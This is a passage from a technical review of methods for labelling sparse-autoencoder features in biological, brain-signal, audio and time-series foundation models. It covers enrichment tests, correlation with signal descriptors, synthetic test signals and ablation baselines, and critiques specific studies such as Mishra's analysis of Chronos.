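These shares are a poor measure of how many features have a usable label. The annotated multiDGD features had an average of about 95 terms each, and some terms appeared on more than 2,500 features. The most common was "immune response", which doesn't distinguish one feature from another in bone marrow. The tool also keeps every term with a p-value below 0.01. There were at least 2,499 candidate terms, so about 25 per feature would pass a single test at that threshold by chance.

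Comparing cells where a feature is most active with cells where it is inactive also tends to compare cell types. If a feature is active mainly in B cells, the genes that differ will include most of those that distinguish B cells from the rest of the marrow, whatever the feature detects within B cells. In a manual analysis, Schuster avoided this by comparing cells of the same type. Among transitional B cells, for example, high activation of one feature was associated with genes for the response to interferon beta, a signalling protein, which gives the feature a much more useful label than "immune response".

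Claye, Marschall and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Interpretable Biological Concepts in Single-cell RNA-seq Foundation Models*, tried to separate genes that cause a feature to activate from genes that only correlate with it. They paired each cell in which the feature was highly active with similar cells in which it was inactive, copied over one gene's value at a time and ranked the genes by how much the activation changed. Even with these better gene lists, nearly half of the features had no interpretation from either an immunologist or the enrichment test.

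### An atlas of Geneformer and scGPT

In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Kendiukhov (2026) trained dictionaries on every layer of Geneformer and scGPT, another widely used single-cell model. Each feature has an activation for each gene in each cell, so its top genes can be read directly from its activations. Kendiukhov tested each feature's top 20 genes against five databases with Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

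| | Geneformer | scGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 18 | 12 |
| Live features | 82,525 | 24,527 |
| Features with at least one annotation | 52.4% | 31.0% |

Annotated features in Geneformer have about eight terms each, far fewer than with scFeatureLens. Many labels are specific, such as the cell cycle for the feature whose top genes include CDK1 and CDC20. But a significant overlap can leave most of a feature's top genes unexplained. If a feature has 20 top genes and a gene set has 200, against a background of 20,000, an overlap of five genes would pass the correction even if no other set did. Unlike a describe-and-predict test, the overlap test also doesn't check whether the feature responds to the other 195 genes in the set.

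Kendiukhov switched off 50 annotated Geneformer features one at a time to test whether each affected predictions more at genes in its annotated set than at other genes. The median feature's effect was 2.36 times as large at genes in its set. Some of this difference is expected, because each feature was chosen for activating strongly on some of those genes. The ratio for scGPT was only 0.98, but that test used a placeholder value for every gene's activity, so it may not have been fair.

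Gene abundance can also confound matches to gene sets. Genes that are abundant in most cells often belong to the same sets, especially sets related to translation (making proteins), so a feature that responds to abundance can look like a translation feature. "Translation" and "cytoplasmic translation" were two of the most common terms that scFeatureLens assigned to Geneformer features. Zhang, Yang and Li (2026), in *Do single-cell foundation models need 512 dimensions for one number?*, approximated a single-cell transformer with three numbers per cell and a set of weights for each gene. After they controlled for gene abundance and detection rate, none of 1,801 gene sets was enriched along the weights they tested. These weights are not dictionary features, so the result does not invalidate the atlas's labels. But comparing each feature's top genes with random genes of similar abundance would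 be an easy way to add the same control.

Genes in the same set often rise and fall together in activity, and a model can learn this without learning which gene controls which. Kendiukhov tested whether Geneformer had learned about control, using data from experiments that suppressed one gene at a time. Suppressing a gene changed at least one Geneformer feature in 92 of 100 cases. For 48 of the suppressed genes, which encode transcription factors, a database lists the genes they control. The features that changed matched those targets for only three of the 48. Retraining the dictionary on cells from several tissues raised this to five, but the five included none of the original three, which suggests that many of these matches occurred by chance.

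Kendiukhov concludes that the models represent which genes are active together but very little of the regulation behind it, and that the limitation lies in Geneformer rather than the dictionary. The evidence fits that conclusion, but the test could easily miss regulation that the models do represent, because it used only 20 cells per suppressed gene, an average of only 2.5 features responded, and the database contains a fraction of the true targets. Kendiukhov's follow-up, *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026), also fits that conclusion. Effects traced through the features of both models predicted whether a gene's activity would rise or fall in gene-suppression experiments with 56.4% accuracy, where guessing would give about 50%. A label such as "cell cycle" on one of these features is therefore best read as "genes that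 are active together during the cell cycle".

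## Correlating features with measured properties of real signals

A program can measure how steeply electricity load rises in any stretch of the record. If a feature is more active where the rise is steeper, "rising load" is a candidate label. This method needs no human annotation, which helps because electricity load has no counterpart to Swiss-Prot or the Gene Ontology. A program can compare a whole dictionary of features with the measured slope as easily as one feature.

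The researcher divides the recordings into segments, usually the model's own patches or windows, and computes a list of properties, or descriptors, for each one. Slope is the gradient of the best-fitting straight line, and volatility is the typical size of the change from one sample to the next. The dominant frequency is the one with the most power, and band power is the power within a chosen range, such as 8 to 12 cycles a second. Complexity measures express how irregular the segment is. The researcher then reduces each feature's activation to one number per segment and correlates it with every descriptor. If $a_j$ holds the activations of feature $j$ and $d_q$ the values of descriptor $q$ on the same segments, the label is

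$$\hat q_j = \arg\max_q \,\lvert \mathrm{corr}(a_j, d_q) \rvert$$

A negative correlation means that the feature is active when the property is low. Features whose best correlation falls below some cut-off stay unlabelled.

The descriptors should describe the signal as the model received it, after any normalisation.

### The catch22 vocabulary

A researcher who picks descriptors by hand may leave out an important one. Lubba, Sethi and colleagues (2019) used data to choose a short general-purpose list, *catch22*. They started with the 7,658 time-series descriptors in the hctsa library and removed those that depend on the mean or variance and those that often failed to return a number. They tested how well each of the remaining 4,791 on its own could separate the classes in 93 datasets, and kept the best 710. They then grouped descriptors that did well on the same datasets and took one from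 each group, which left 22. Classifiers that used only these 22 had a mean accuracy of 71.7%, compared with 77.2% for all 4,791.

| Group | Number | Examples of what the descriptors measure |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution of values | 2 | The most common value |
| Simple timing | 3 | Longest run above the mean; spacing of extreme values |
| Linear autocorrelation | 5 | How soon the series stops resembling itself; share of power at low frequencies |
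| Nonlinear autocorrelation | 3 | Whether the series looks different when reversed in time |
| Successive differences | 5 | Longest run of decreases; share of steps above a small size |
| Fluctuation scaling | 2 | How fluctuations grow with the length of the stretch |
| Others | 2 | Length of the repeating cycle |

The time-reversal descriptor is the average of $(x_{t+1}-x_t)^3$. It is 6 for the series [0, 3, 2, 1, 0] and −6 for the same series reversed. A feature that correlates with this descriptor distinguishes a sudden rise and slow decline from a slow rise and sudden decline, although both patterns have the same variance.

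catch22 has some gaps when used for labelling features. *Beyond Mean Frametime* (2026) points out that it z-scores each series, so it describes shape and not scale, and that an extended version, catch24, adds the mean and standard deviation. Applying catch22 to single patches therefore removes differences in level between them, although a forecaster that normalises the whole window still receives those differences. catch22 also has no descriptor for slope. *Interpretable model-free inference of parametric variation across time-series data* (2026) notes that simple measures such as the mean and the linear gradient are rare even in hctsa. Short patches cause problems too. On a dataset of 24-sample series, 2,678 of hctsa's measures failed for at least one series. Some of the 22 descriptors also make poor labels, because few grid operators could use a label such as "exponential fit to successive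 distances in 2-d embedding space".

A researcher can add slope and level by hand or use a larger library of descriptors. *Statistical comparisons of time-series feature sets on classification tasks* (2026) lists several libraries, including tsfresh, which has 783 descriptors. But each added descriptor raises the chance of a false match.

### How many labels arise by chance

Suppose a dictionary has 8,192 features, the size Mishra used for each layer of Chronos, and a researcher correlates each feature with ten descriptors over 100 independent windows. Any correlation above 0.3 in absolute value earns a label. If a feature and a descriptor are unrelated and roughly follow bell curves, the standard test converts a correlation $r$ over $n$ windows into

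$$t = r\sqrt{\frac{n-2}{1-r^2}} = 0.3\sqrt{\frac{98}{0.91}} \approx 3.11$$

A value at least this far from zero has a probability of about 0.0024 for any one pair. With 81,920 pairs, about 200 features would receive a label even if none of them responded to any of the ten properties. With the 783 measures in tsfresh, about 15,600 pairs would pass by chance.

Overlapping windows make chance matches much more common. If the 100 windows contain only as much information as 25 independent ones, the probability that a feature passes for an unrelated descriptor rises to about 0.145, and roughly 6,500 of the 8,192 features would pass for at least one of ten such descriptors.

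The simplest remedy is more data, because with 1,000 independent windows practically no chance correlation reaches 0.3. Held-out data also works well. If the researcher recalculates the correlations for the 200 chance labels on another 100 independent windows, fewer than one should pass again. As with diagnoses, the new windows have to come from other patients or other periods.

Feature activations rarely follow a bell curve, since most are zero. If a feature is active in only two segments out of 100, its correlations depend almost entirely on those two. A permutation test accounts for this. The researcher pairs activations with the wrong segments, repeats the whole search, and records the largest correlation. After many repetitions, the value exceeded by only 5% of these searches becomes the cut-off for correlations in the real data. The shuffling has to keep neighbouring segments together,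 for example by swapping whole recordings, because shuffling single segments destroys the slow variation that produces many false matches.

Neither remedy helps when two descriptors overlap, since a correlation with slope can be real and still be due to volatility. Partial correlation estimates how far a feature $a$ follows descriptor $d$ once the effect of another descriptor $e$ has gone:

$$r_{ad\cdot e} = \frac{r_{ad} - r_{ae}\,r_{de}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{ae}^2)(1-r_{de}^2)}}$$

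Suppose a feature correlates at 0.74 with slope and 0.70 with volatility, and the two descriptors correlate at 0.90 with each other. Controlling for the other descriptor, the partial correlation is 0.35 for slope and 0.12 for volatility, so slope is the better label. If the descriptors correlated at 0.99, small measurement errors would determine the result, and "slope or volatility" would be the more accurate label.

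### What whole layers of brain-signal models contain

Brain signals have the richest set of existing terms for labelling features, because neurologists and engineers have measured these signals for decades. *What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) compares 63 established quantities with the internal activity of three foundation models for electroencephalograms: CSBrain, CBraMod and LaBraM.

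| Family | Quantities | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shape over time | 10 | Average change from one sample to the next |
| Power spectrum | 16 | Share of power in the alpha band (8–13 Hz) |
| Changes in rhythm strength | 11 | How much a rhythm's strength varies within a segment |
| Complexity | 7 | Irregularity in the order of neighbouring values |
| Coupling between rhythms | 5 | Whether a fast rhythm is stronger at one phase of a slow one |
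| Relations between channels | 14 | Average correlation between electrodes |

The five tasks were detecting depression, stress and seizures, classifying seizure types, and scoring sleep stages. Three models, five tasks and 63 quantities give 945 combinations.

The first method used ridge regression, a linear regression that penalises large weights, to predict each quantity from a layer's activity. The predictions met the study's criterion in 847 combinations (89.6%). That criterion was low, requiring a regression to explain only 4% of the variation and slightly more than shuffled data gave, but for the power spectrum the regressions typically explained 70% to 85%.

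The second method tested whether the model uses the information. The researchers removed the directions that vary with a quantity from the layer's activity, ran the rest of the model, and measured how much worse it did on the task. Performance dropped reliably in 648 combinations (68.6%), while in 199 the quantity was present but removing it had no confirmed effect. For LaBraM on seizure detection, all 63 quantities counted as used, which suggests that the test is not very selective. Many of them overlap, so removing one probably removes part of several others. When the researchers merged quantities within a family that correlated at 0.8 or more, the family's total effect barely changed. This rules out double counting as the reason for that total, but it doesn't identify which of the overlapping quantities the model relies on.

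For the third method, they trained a simple classifier on the quantities confirmed for each model and task, and calculated how much of the model's advantage over random inputs it recovered:

$$\text{closure} = \frac{M_{\text{quantities}} - M_{\text{random}}}{M_{\text{model}} - M_{\text{random}}}$$

The closure figure for CSBrain on sleep staging is (0.741 − 0.191) / (0.792 − 0.191), or 91.5%. The average was 79.3%, ranging from about 99% for depression to 56% for stress. However, a classifier can match a model's accuracy by using different information. A classifier that used only the power in five frequency bands scored 0.693 on seizure types, better than the confirmed quantities did for any of the three models (0.597 to 0.630). The closure figures therefore show that established quantities carry much of the information needed for these tasks, but not that the models compute them.

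None of these results labels a feature, because all three methods use the activity of a whole layer. A regression can combine 200 numbers to recover alpha power even if no single direction follows it closely, as Duan found with heart-signal measurements. To label individual features, researchers would need to train a sparse autoencoder on the layer, match each feature to a quantity in one group of patients, and confirm the match in another. They would also need to show that the feature follows its quantity more closely than other features that are active equally often.

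In *From Perturbation Sensitivity to Sparse Autoencoder Feature Interpretation*, Cao, Li and Zhu (2026) took features that responded strongly when they filtered the alpha band out of the signal, and correlated them with the share of alpha power in unedited recordings. The mean absolute correlation was 0.143, compared with 0.101 for equally active control features. It was higher than the control in all 27 combinations of model, dataset and layer, but it accounts for only about 2% of the variation. The average correlation was also negative in 23 of the 27, so most of these features would be poor candidates for the label "alpha". These are averages over a broad group of features, and a few may follow alpha power much more closely.

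A regression on all the features of a dictionary at once falls between testing a whole layer and testing a single feature. In *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders*, Paek, Zang and colleagues (2025) measured pitch, loudness and brightness in music recordings, partly because audio models could not yet describe features as reliably as language models do for text. Linear classifiers on the features chose the correct pitch from 66 options 75% to 87% of the time. Loudness and brightness were each divided into 20 levels, and accuracy was 17% to 63% for loudness and 17% to 46% for brightness. The classifier's weights indicate which features contribute to a note such as C4, but a feature with a large weight may also contribute to many other notes.

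### TSAE: better reconstruction without better labels

Liu and Xie designed a sparse autoencoder, TSAE, specifically for forecasters with several variables, and a protocol called TSEVAL for checking its features. TSAE has one dictionary shared by all variables and a small private dictionary for each. It rebuilds the vector $h$ for a patch of variable $c$ as

$$\hat h = D^{\text{sh}} z^{\text{sh}} + D^{\text{priv}}_c z^{\text{priv}} + b$$

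In TSAE, a private feature for oil temperature can be active only on oil temperature, so part of its label is known in advance. Each feature has a gate, which decides whether it is active, and a separate estimate of how strongly it is active. The sparsity penalty applies to the gate, so it does not directly shrink the strength that researchers want to compare with slope or volatility. Another penalty discourages features from switching on and off between similar neighbouring patches. In the last stage of training, TSAE also learns to preserve the forecasts.

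TSEVAL has six axes:

| Axis | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Fidelity | Error in rebuilding the forecaster's internal activity |
| Coherence | Whether a feature's activity concentrates in particular variables and contexts |
| Calibration | How closely activation follows the best match among eight measured motifs |
| Forecast sensitivity | Change in forecast error when the feature is set to zero |
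| Hidden control | Effect of subtracting the same direction from the original activity |
| Input baselines | Whether features add anything to methods that highlight influential inputs |

The motifs include slope, volatility, range, curvature and spikes. Liu and Xie compared TSAE with four other sparse autoencoders on PatchTST, using three datasets of power-transformer measurements, two hourly (ETTh1 and ETTh2) and one at 15-minute intervals (ETTm1). In the table, L1 is the older design that penalizes activation size, Gated determines whether a feature is active separately from how strongly, and JumpReLU sets activations below a threshold to zero. Error is reconstruction error times 1,000, and correlation is with the measured motifs. All figures are averages over three training runs.

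| Autoencoder | ETTh1 error | ETTh1 correlation | ETTh2 error | ETTh2 correlation | ETTm1 error | ETTm1 correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSAE | 13.44 | 0.541 | 6.04 | 0.571 | 10.35 | 0.571 |
| L1 | 13.59 | 0.653 | 7.99 | 0.600 | 11.44 | 0.565 |
| Gated | 16.39 | 0.523 | 8.19 | 0.604 | 13.49 | 0.548 |
| TopK | 30.54 | 0.622 | 9.88 | 0.498 | 19.92 | 0.598 |
| JumpReLU | 20.69 | 0.587 | 10.86 | 0.752 | 17.09 | 0.568 |

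TSAE has the lowest reconstruction error on every dataset but never the highest correlation. On ETTh2 and ETTm1, the autoencoder with the highest error also has the highest correlation. Many of the differences in correlation are small compared with the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of 0.106 for TSAE on ETTh1, though JumpReLU's lead over TSAE on ETTh2 is clearer. The results show no sign that lower error brings higher correlation, which agrees with Duan's finding for heart-signal models.

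TSAE may also reconstruct better partly because it is larger. Every design gives each patch access to 2,048 features, but with seven variables TSAE's shared and private dictionaries total up to 3,584. On DLinear, the single-layer linear forecaster, the Gated and JumpReLU versions reconstructed better than TSAE.

On a fourth dataset, of weather measurements, all five correlations fell between 0.310 and 0.321, although the largest reconstruction error was more than twice the smallest. The choice of autoencoder made little difference there, so the list of motifs may be what limits the match.

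Liu and Xie did not recalculate the slope and volatility correlations of their four selected features on held-out data, so those figures need more caution than these averages.

### The nearest item on the list

Even a correlation that survives all these checks only identifies the closest descriptor among those tested. Suppose a feature responds to the largest single jump within a patch, but researchers test only volatility, range and slope. The feature will probably correlate with volatility and receive that label. Adding "largest jump" to the list of descriptors changes the label, although the feature is the same. Researchers can test how much labels depend on the list by adding related descriptors and counting how many labels change.

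Correlation can also miss a feature whose property is on the list. Suppose slopes follow a bell curve and a feature switches fully on for the steepest 1% of rises and is otherwise silent. It detects steep rises perfectly, but its correlation with slope is only

$$\frac{\varphi(2.33)}{\sqrt{0.01 \times 0.99}} \approx 0.27$$

where $\varphi$ is the height of the standard bell curve at the threshold. A cut-off of 0.3 would leave this feature unlabelled. AUROC, with the steepest 1% of segments as the positive cases, would be 1. Plotting the average activation at each level of slope would also reveal the threshold and lead to the better label "very steep rise".

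Real recordings may never let us distinguish between the remaining candidate labels, because large jumps and high volatility usually occur together. Artificial test signals can contain one without the other.

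## Testing features on synthetic signals with known properties

A short program can generate artificial test signals. The researcher sets the trend, seasonality, level shift, frequency and noise of each signal, varies one property at a time, and records how each feature's activation changes. Nobody has to annotate the signals, because their properties are known from the program's settings.

The generators are usually simple. Pandey and colleagues, for example, produce a level shift of size $\Delta$ at time $\tau$ by adding a step to random noise $\eta_t$:

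$$x_t = \eta_t + \Delta\,\mathbf{1}[t \ge \tau]$$

If the researcher draws new noise for every signal, some of the change in activation will come from the noise. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamical Parameters*, avoid this by generating pairs of series from the same random numbers $\varepsilon$, with only one setting changed. If $G$ is the generator and the settings $z^A$ and $z^B$ differ in one property, the effect of that property on feature $j$ is the average over many draws of

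$$a_j\big(G(z^B, \varepsilon)\big) - a_j\big(G(z^A, \varepsilon)\big)$$

The suite also needs signals that lack the property, because a model can learn "no square shape" as easily as "square shape" (*CENDRe*, 2026). *CENDRe*, a method for extracting concepts from time-series models, comes with synthetic data that mark where a pattern is missing as well as where it occurs.

### Separating frequency from amplitude

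Suppose a feature becomes more active when a researcher raises the frequency of a sine wave. It may detect frequency, but the wave has also become steeper. A wave with amplitude $A$ and frequency $f$ around a level $c$,

$$x_t = c + A\sin(2\pi f t + \phi)$$

has a maximum slope of $2\pi f A$, so doubling either the frequency or the amplitude doubles the slope. Four hourly signals with $c = 10$ are enough to separate the three explanations. The last three columns give made-up activations for an ideal feature of each kind.

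| Period | Amplitude | Maximum slope per hour | Frequency feature | Amplitude feature | Steepness feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 1 | 0.26 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 12 hours | 1 | 0.52 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| 24 hours | 2 | 0.52 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| 12 hours | 2 | 1.05 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The second and third signals are the informative ones, because only the steepness feature responds equally to both. With eight phases $\phi$ and 20 draws of noise for each row, the test takes 640 short signals. The researcher should look at each phase separately before averaging, since a feature active only at the peak of a wave detects peaks rather than cycles.

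Testing a feature at only two frequencies is not enough if it responds most to one in between. *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* (2026) describes tests of networks trained to predict activity in the mouse visual cortex. The tests use a grid of striped patterns and measure the effect of contrast at the orientation and frequency to which each unit responds most. For a time series, the equivalent is to find the period at which the feature is most active and then vary the amplitude at that period.

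Normalisation can remove the differences between these signals. Chronos divides by the mean absolute value, which is 10 for all four signals, so it preserves their differences. If the level were 0, the mean absolute value would be $2A/\pi$, and waves of amplitude 1 and 2 would be identical after scaling. In a model that z-scores its input, they would be identical at any level. With such a model, the researcher could instead double the amplitude only in the last two days of a three-week window. After z-scoring, the amplitude in those two days is 2.49 instead of 1.41, but the amplitude in the rest of the window falls from 1.41 to 1.25, so the change is not perfectly isolated.

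Z-scoring can also change which property of a signal a parameter mainly controls. Pandey and colleagues generate trends as $x_t = \beta t + \varepsilon_t$ and z-score each series by default. In a series of 100 samples with a noise standard deviation of 1, raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.2 makes the normalised slope only 4% steeper but roughly halves the normalised noise, from 0.33 to 0.17. A feature that tracks $\beta$ may therefore be responding to smoothness rather than slope.

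### Ten labels for the features of Chronos

Mishra's *Dissecting Chronos*, from March 2026, is the largest study to label features this way. Mishra used the large version of Chronos, which has 710 million parameters. Its encoder reads the past values, its decoder produces the forecast, and cross-attention carries information from the encoder to the decoder. Each token is a single value, rounded to one of 4,096 levels. Mishra trained TopK autoencoders at six points in the model, each with 8,192 features, of which 64 could be active at a time.

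The test signals contained trends, seasonality, level shifts, frequency sweeps and noise of changing strength. Mishra correlated each feature's activations on these signals with the known properties and gave the feature whichever of ten labels matched best. If no correlation reached a threshold, Mishra labelled the feature "unknown". The paper does not give the threshold's value.

| Point in the model | Share labelled | Most common labels (number of features) |
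|---|---|---|
| Encoder block 5 | 4.9% | High frequency (97), high volatility (68), upward level shift (66) |
| Encoder block 11 | 25.8% | Upward level shift (1,024), noise (413), high volatility (268) |
| Encoder block 23, the last | 59.8% | Seasonality (1,439), upward level shift (1,097), high frequency (668) |
| Decoder block 11 | 3.1% | Low frequency (83), seasonality (33), low volatility (33) |
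| Cross-attention output in decoder block 11 | 4.2% | Seasonality (91), low frequency (82), low volatility (43) |
| Decoder block 23, the last | 5.5% | Low volatility (94), low frequency (93), seasonality (64) |

Of the 49,152 features, 8,462 (17.2%) received a label, more than half of them in the last encoder block. Mishra interprets the encoder as a hierarchy, with simple local patterns in the early layers, detection of abrupt changes in the middle, and a full description of the series at the end.

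The differences in coverage may mainly reflect how many features were active. Mishra reports that 4.8% of features were active at all in encoder block 5, 23.3% in block 11 and 54.0% in block 23, which is almost the same as the shares with a label. The two sets of shares can't come from exactly the same measurement, since slightly more features have a label than were active, but they suggest that nearly every active encoder feature received a label and that most of the "unknown" ones were inactive. If so, the last block has the most labels mainly because its dictionary has the most active features, and the threshold was easy to pass.

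Some of the labels are doubtful too. Encoder block 11 has 1,024 features labelled as upward level shifts and fewer than ten labelled as downward ones, although forecasting presumably requires detecting both. A feature that responds to high values would be active after every upward shift, so it could be mislabelled as a shift detector. Testing it on a series that climbs gradually to the same height would show which it is. A frequency sweep with constant amplitude gets steeper as its frequency rises, so a feature that responds to steepness could be mislabelled "high frequency".

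### What removing the features measured

Mishra then tested whether the features matter for forecasting, using real data from power transformers. To remove a feature, Mishra set its activation to zero, decoded the remaining features, and put the result back into the model in place of the original activity. Mishra removed features both one at a time and cumulatively, and measured forecast error with the continuous ranked probability score, which compares a range of sampled forecasts with the true value and is lower for better forecasts.

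| Encoder block | Features | Mean increase, one removed | Median increase | Largest increase | Error during cumulative removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 64 | 3.05 | 0.95 | 26.32 | 7.05 to 21.54 |
| 11 | 64 | 5.15 | 1.26 | 38.61 | 2.61 to 25.32 |
| 23 | 64 | 3.73 | 2.98 | 11.65 | 3.62 to 2.73 |
| 23, longer run | 200 | 2.37 | 2.37 | 2.44 | 3.59 to 3.58 |

All 392 single removals raised the error, and Mishra concludes that every tested feature carries information that the model uses. (The number of different features may be as low as 328, because both runs on block 23 may have included the same 64.)

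The longer run makes this conclusion hard to accept. Removing any one of the 200 features raised the error by almost the same amount, 2.37 on average with a standard deviation of 0.03, yet removing all 200 together did not raise it. Mishra suggests that the last encoder block contains features that help in other domains but not on the transformer data, so removing them adapts the model to the task. That could explain why the cumulative error did not rise, but not why all 200 features had nearly the same effect when removed one at a time.

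A more likely reason is the baseline. Mishra compared each single removal with the untouched model, but removing a feature also replaces the original activity $h$ with the autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction $\hat h$. If $E$ is the forecast error and $\hat h_{-j}$ is the reconstruction without feature $j$, the reported increase is

$$E(\hat h_{-j}) - E(h) = \underbrace{E(\hat h_{-j}) - E(\hat h)}_{\text{effect of the feature}} + \underbrace{E(\hat h) - E(h)}_{\text{cost of reconstruction}}$$

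The second term is the same for every feature. If it was about 2.37 and the 200 features had almost no effect, removing any one of them would raise the error by about 2.37. The cumulative run would include that increase from the start and stay flat, as it did. The untouched model would then have an error of about 1.2, and reconstruction alone would roughly triple it.

This is an inference from the published numbers, but the starting errors of the cumulative runs support it. The three 64-feature runs used the same forecaster and settings, so their starting errors should have been equal if they had begun with the untouched model. They were 7.05, 2.61 and 3.62. The first recorded step already had one feature missing, which may be why block 5 started so high.

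Measuring $E(\hat h)$, the error with the full reconstruction and no feature removed, would answer the question. Liu and Xie use this baseline in TSEVAL. A simpler check is to "remove" a feature that is never active on the test data. This leaves the reconstruction unchanged, so any increase in error must come from the reconstruction itself.

The effect of reconstruction on a model's error is hard to predict. Yıldırım measured it for the small PatchTST models and found changes of between −1.0% and +0.4% on the four transformer datasets.

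Some of Mishra's features probably matter. In blocks 5 and 11, half of the single-feature removals raised forecast error by about 1 or less, so the error that reconstruction adds to every run can't account for increases of 26 or 38 unless removing most features improved the forecasts. Removing feature 4616 in block 11 had the largest effect, about 30 times the median. The size of that effect is uncertain because removing this feature alone apparently did more damage than removing 64 features together, and these runs used only 256 windows with four sampled forecasts each, which Mishra calls statistically limited.

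Removing features also does little to confirm their labels. Block 11 has many level-shift labels and the largest removal effects, and Mishra argues from this that Chronos relies on detecting abrupt changes. But the paper gives no label for feature 4616, so the only link between the labels and the effects is that both are found in block 11.

### Other dictionaries from 2026

*Finding the Zeitgeist in Time Series Foundation Models* (Divo, Kraus and colleagues, 2026) applies sparse autoencoders to Chronos-2, a newer model from the same family. The paper reports features that align with coherent temporal patterns and calls this a first step towards interpreting such models without supervision. The abstract doesn't give the share of features that align or a score for the match, so it can't be used for a comparison with Mishra's 17.2%.

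*TimeSAE*, a study of MOMENT from the same year, relies on steering instead of correlation. It reports that changing certain features shifts the forecasts in predictable, linear ways. Its autoencoder recovers only 79% of the variation in the model's activity, and its interventions need the same baseline as Mishra's.

### From test signals to real ones

The generator determines which labels are possible, as a list of descriptors does. In an extreme case, *Exploring Representations and Interventions in Time Series Foundation Models* (2024) uses only two kinds of series, constant and sinusoidal. A direction that separates them could represent periodicity, variance or the presence of any change. Adding a third kind, random noise without a cycle, would rule out some of these readings.

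Real signals also mix properties. Pandey and colleagues trained linear probes on series with a single property and applied them to mixtures, made by adding two series or by switching from one to the other and back. The probes recovered the original settings less accurately from the mixtures. A feature that follows the slope of a clean trend may therefore behave differently when the series also has a daily cycle. Testing each property alone and combined with another would show this, although the number of test signals grows quickly.

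Responses tend to be stronger on synthetic signals. McCallum and Grierson (2026), in *Feature Encoding in VAE-based Audio Decoders*, measured how closely single units in a music-generating model follow the properties of a sound. They trained three versions of the model, one each on strings, drums and vocals.

| Test sounds | Property | Mean absolute correlation | Multiple of chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
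| Pure tones | Pitch | 0.45 | 5.1 |
| Regular pulses | Tempo | 0.76 | 8.6 |
| Real music | Average over pitch, tempo and two measures of the spectrum | 0.25 | 2.8 |

The chance level of about 0.09 comes from repeating the analysis with shuffled data. The comparison is not exact because the figure for real music includes two properties that the synthetic sounds did not test. Still, a unit that follows pitch well in pure tones may follow it only loosely in a song, where many other things also change. Nonlinear probes that combined many units did much better on real music, explaining 56% of the variation on average, which fits Duan's finding for heart-signal models.

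A pure sine wave or a perfect step may also be unlike anything in the training data, and a feature's response to it may then be unrelated to what the feature does on real inputs. This is less of a worry for Chronos than for most models because its developers added artificial series to its training data, as *Aionoscope* (2026), a synthetic test suite, points out. But they generated those series from Gaussian processes, which typically give smooth or gently repeating curves, so a sudden level shift could still be unlike anything Chronos was trained on.

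As with the shuffled protein model, some responses may come from the input rather than from training. *What Does an Observability Foundation Model Know?* (Mavani, Atri and Ji, 2026) tested this on real data with Toto, a forecaster for measurements from computer systems. A linear classifier trained on Toto's internal activity distinguished short from medium sampling intervals with an average F1 of 0.766. The same classifier reached 0.547 on a copy of Toto with random weights, and the best model trained directly on the raw input reached 0.633, so training helped with this property. But for the number of series recorded together, a model trained on the raw input reached 0.961, while the classifier on Toto's activity reached only 0.471.

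Even a feature that tracks a property perfectly may have little to do with the forecast. Yang and colleagues tested nine pretrained forecasters on synthetic series and checked how well linear probes could recover settings such as slope and frequency. Because the settings can't be recovered exactly from a short, noisy series, they compared each probe with an ideal observer who knows the kind of series and the noise level. In 42 of 63 combinations of model and setting, the probe's correlation was more than 95% of the ideal observer's. But when they changed the setting, the forecasts typically moved in the right direction by only 46% of the expected amount. In three models, a change in slope moved the forecast in the wrong direction.

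Researchers can avoid unfamiliar inputs and reduce the problem of mixed properties by changing only one thing in a real recording.

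## Changing the input or the feature and watching the response

If a heart-signal feature is active on beats with a wide main spike, a researcher can narrow only that spike in one recording and run the model again. A drop in activation is better evidence that the feature responds to width than a correlation across recordings, because patients with wide spikes also differ in other ways. Researchers can also keep the recording the same and change the feature inside the model, which shows how the feature affects the output.

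### Removing part of a recording

The simplest edit is occlusion, which replaces one stretch $r$ of the input and measures how much the activation of feature $j$ falls:

$$\Delta_j(r) = a_j(x) - a_j(x_{\setminus r})$$

Changing each stretch of the signal in turn and measuring the feature's response shows which parts the feature depends on, including parts outside the patch where it is active.

Removing a segment of the input means choosing values to replace it. In an electricity record, zeros look like a blackout, the average load leaves a step at each edge, and a straight line is unusually smooth. The feature may respond to any of these, so trying several replacements is worthwhile. Normalising the window after the edit also changes the values outside the segment. If a spike accounts for half of a window's variance, flattening it makes every other fluctuation about 1.4 times as large after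 z-scoring.

Occlusion does not suit rhythms that run through a whole recording. For these, researchers filter out a single frequency band, such as 8 to 12 cycles a second.

### Changing one DNA letter at a time

*The evolution of gene regulation in mammalian cerebellum development* describes *in-silico* mutagenesis of DNA as changing each position to every other possible letter and measuring the effect on a model's prediction. A sequence of $L$ letters therefore needs $3L$ edited copies. Chao, Magzoub and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting dynamic expression patterns in budding yeast*, did this with Shorkie, a model of gene activity they had pretrained on 165 fungal genomes. They covered 500 letters around the start of each of 3,459 genes, which comes to about 5.2 million edited sequences. Attribution methods such as DeepLIFT estimate a score for each letter without a separate run for every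 change.

A program called TF-MoDISco picks out short stretches where these scores are high, called seqlets, then aligns them and groups similar ones into motifs. Another program, TomTom, compares each motif with a database of known binding sites, and the closest match becomes the motif's label. *Multiscale footprints reveal the organization of cis-regulatory elements* follows these steps and then uses a newer tool, finemo, to find where each motif occurs. *ChromBPNet* uses a faster version of TF-MoDISco, modisco-lite, with a million seqlets for its large analyses.

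With Shorkie, this procedure found the motifs of several known yeast proteins without anyone summarising examples. A version of Shorkie without pretraining missed key motifs. These studies explain a model's prediction, but the procedure would also work for a single feature, with the feature's activation in place of the prediction.

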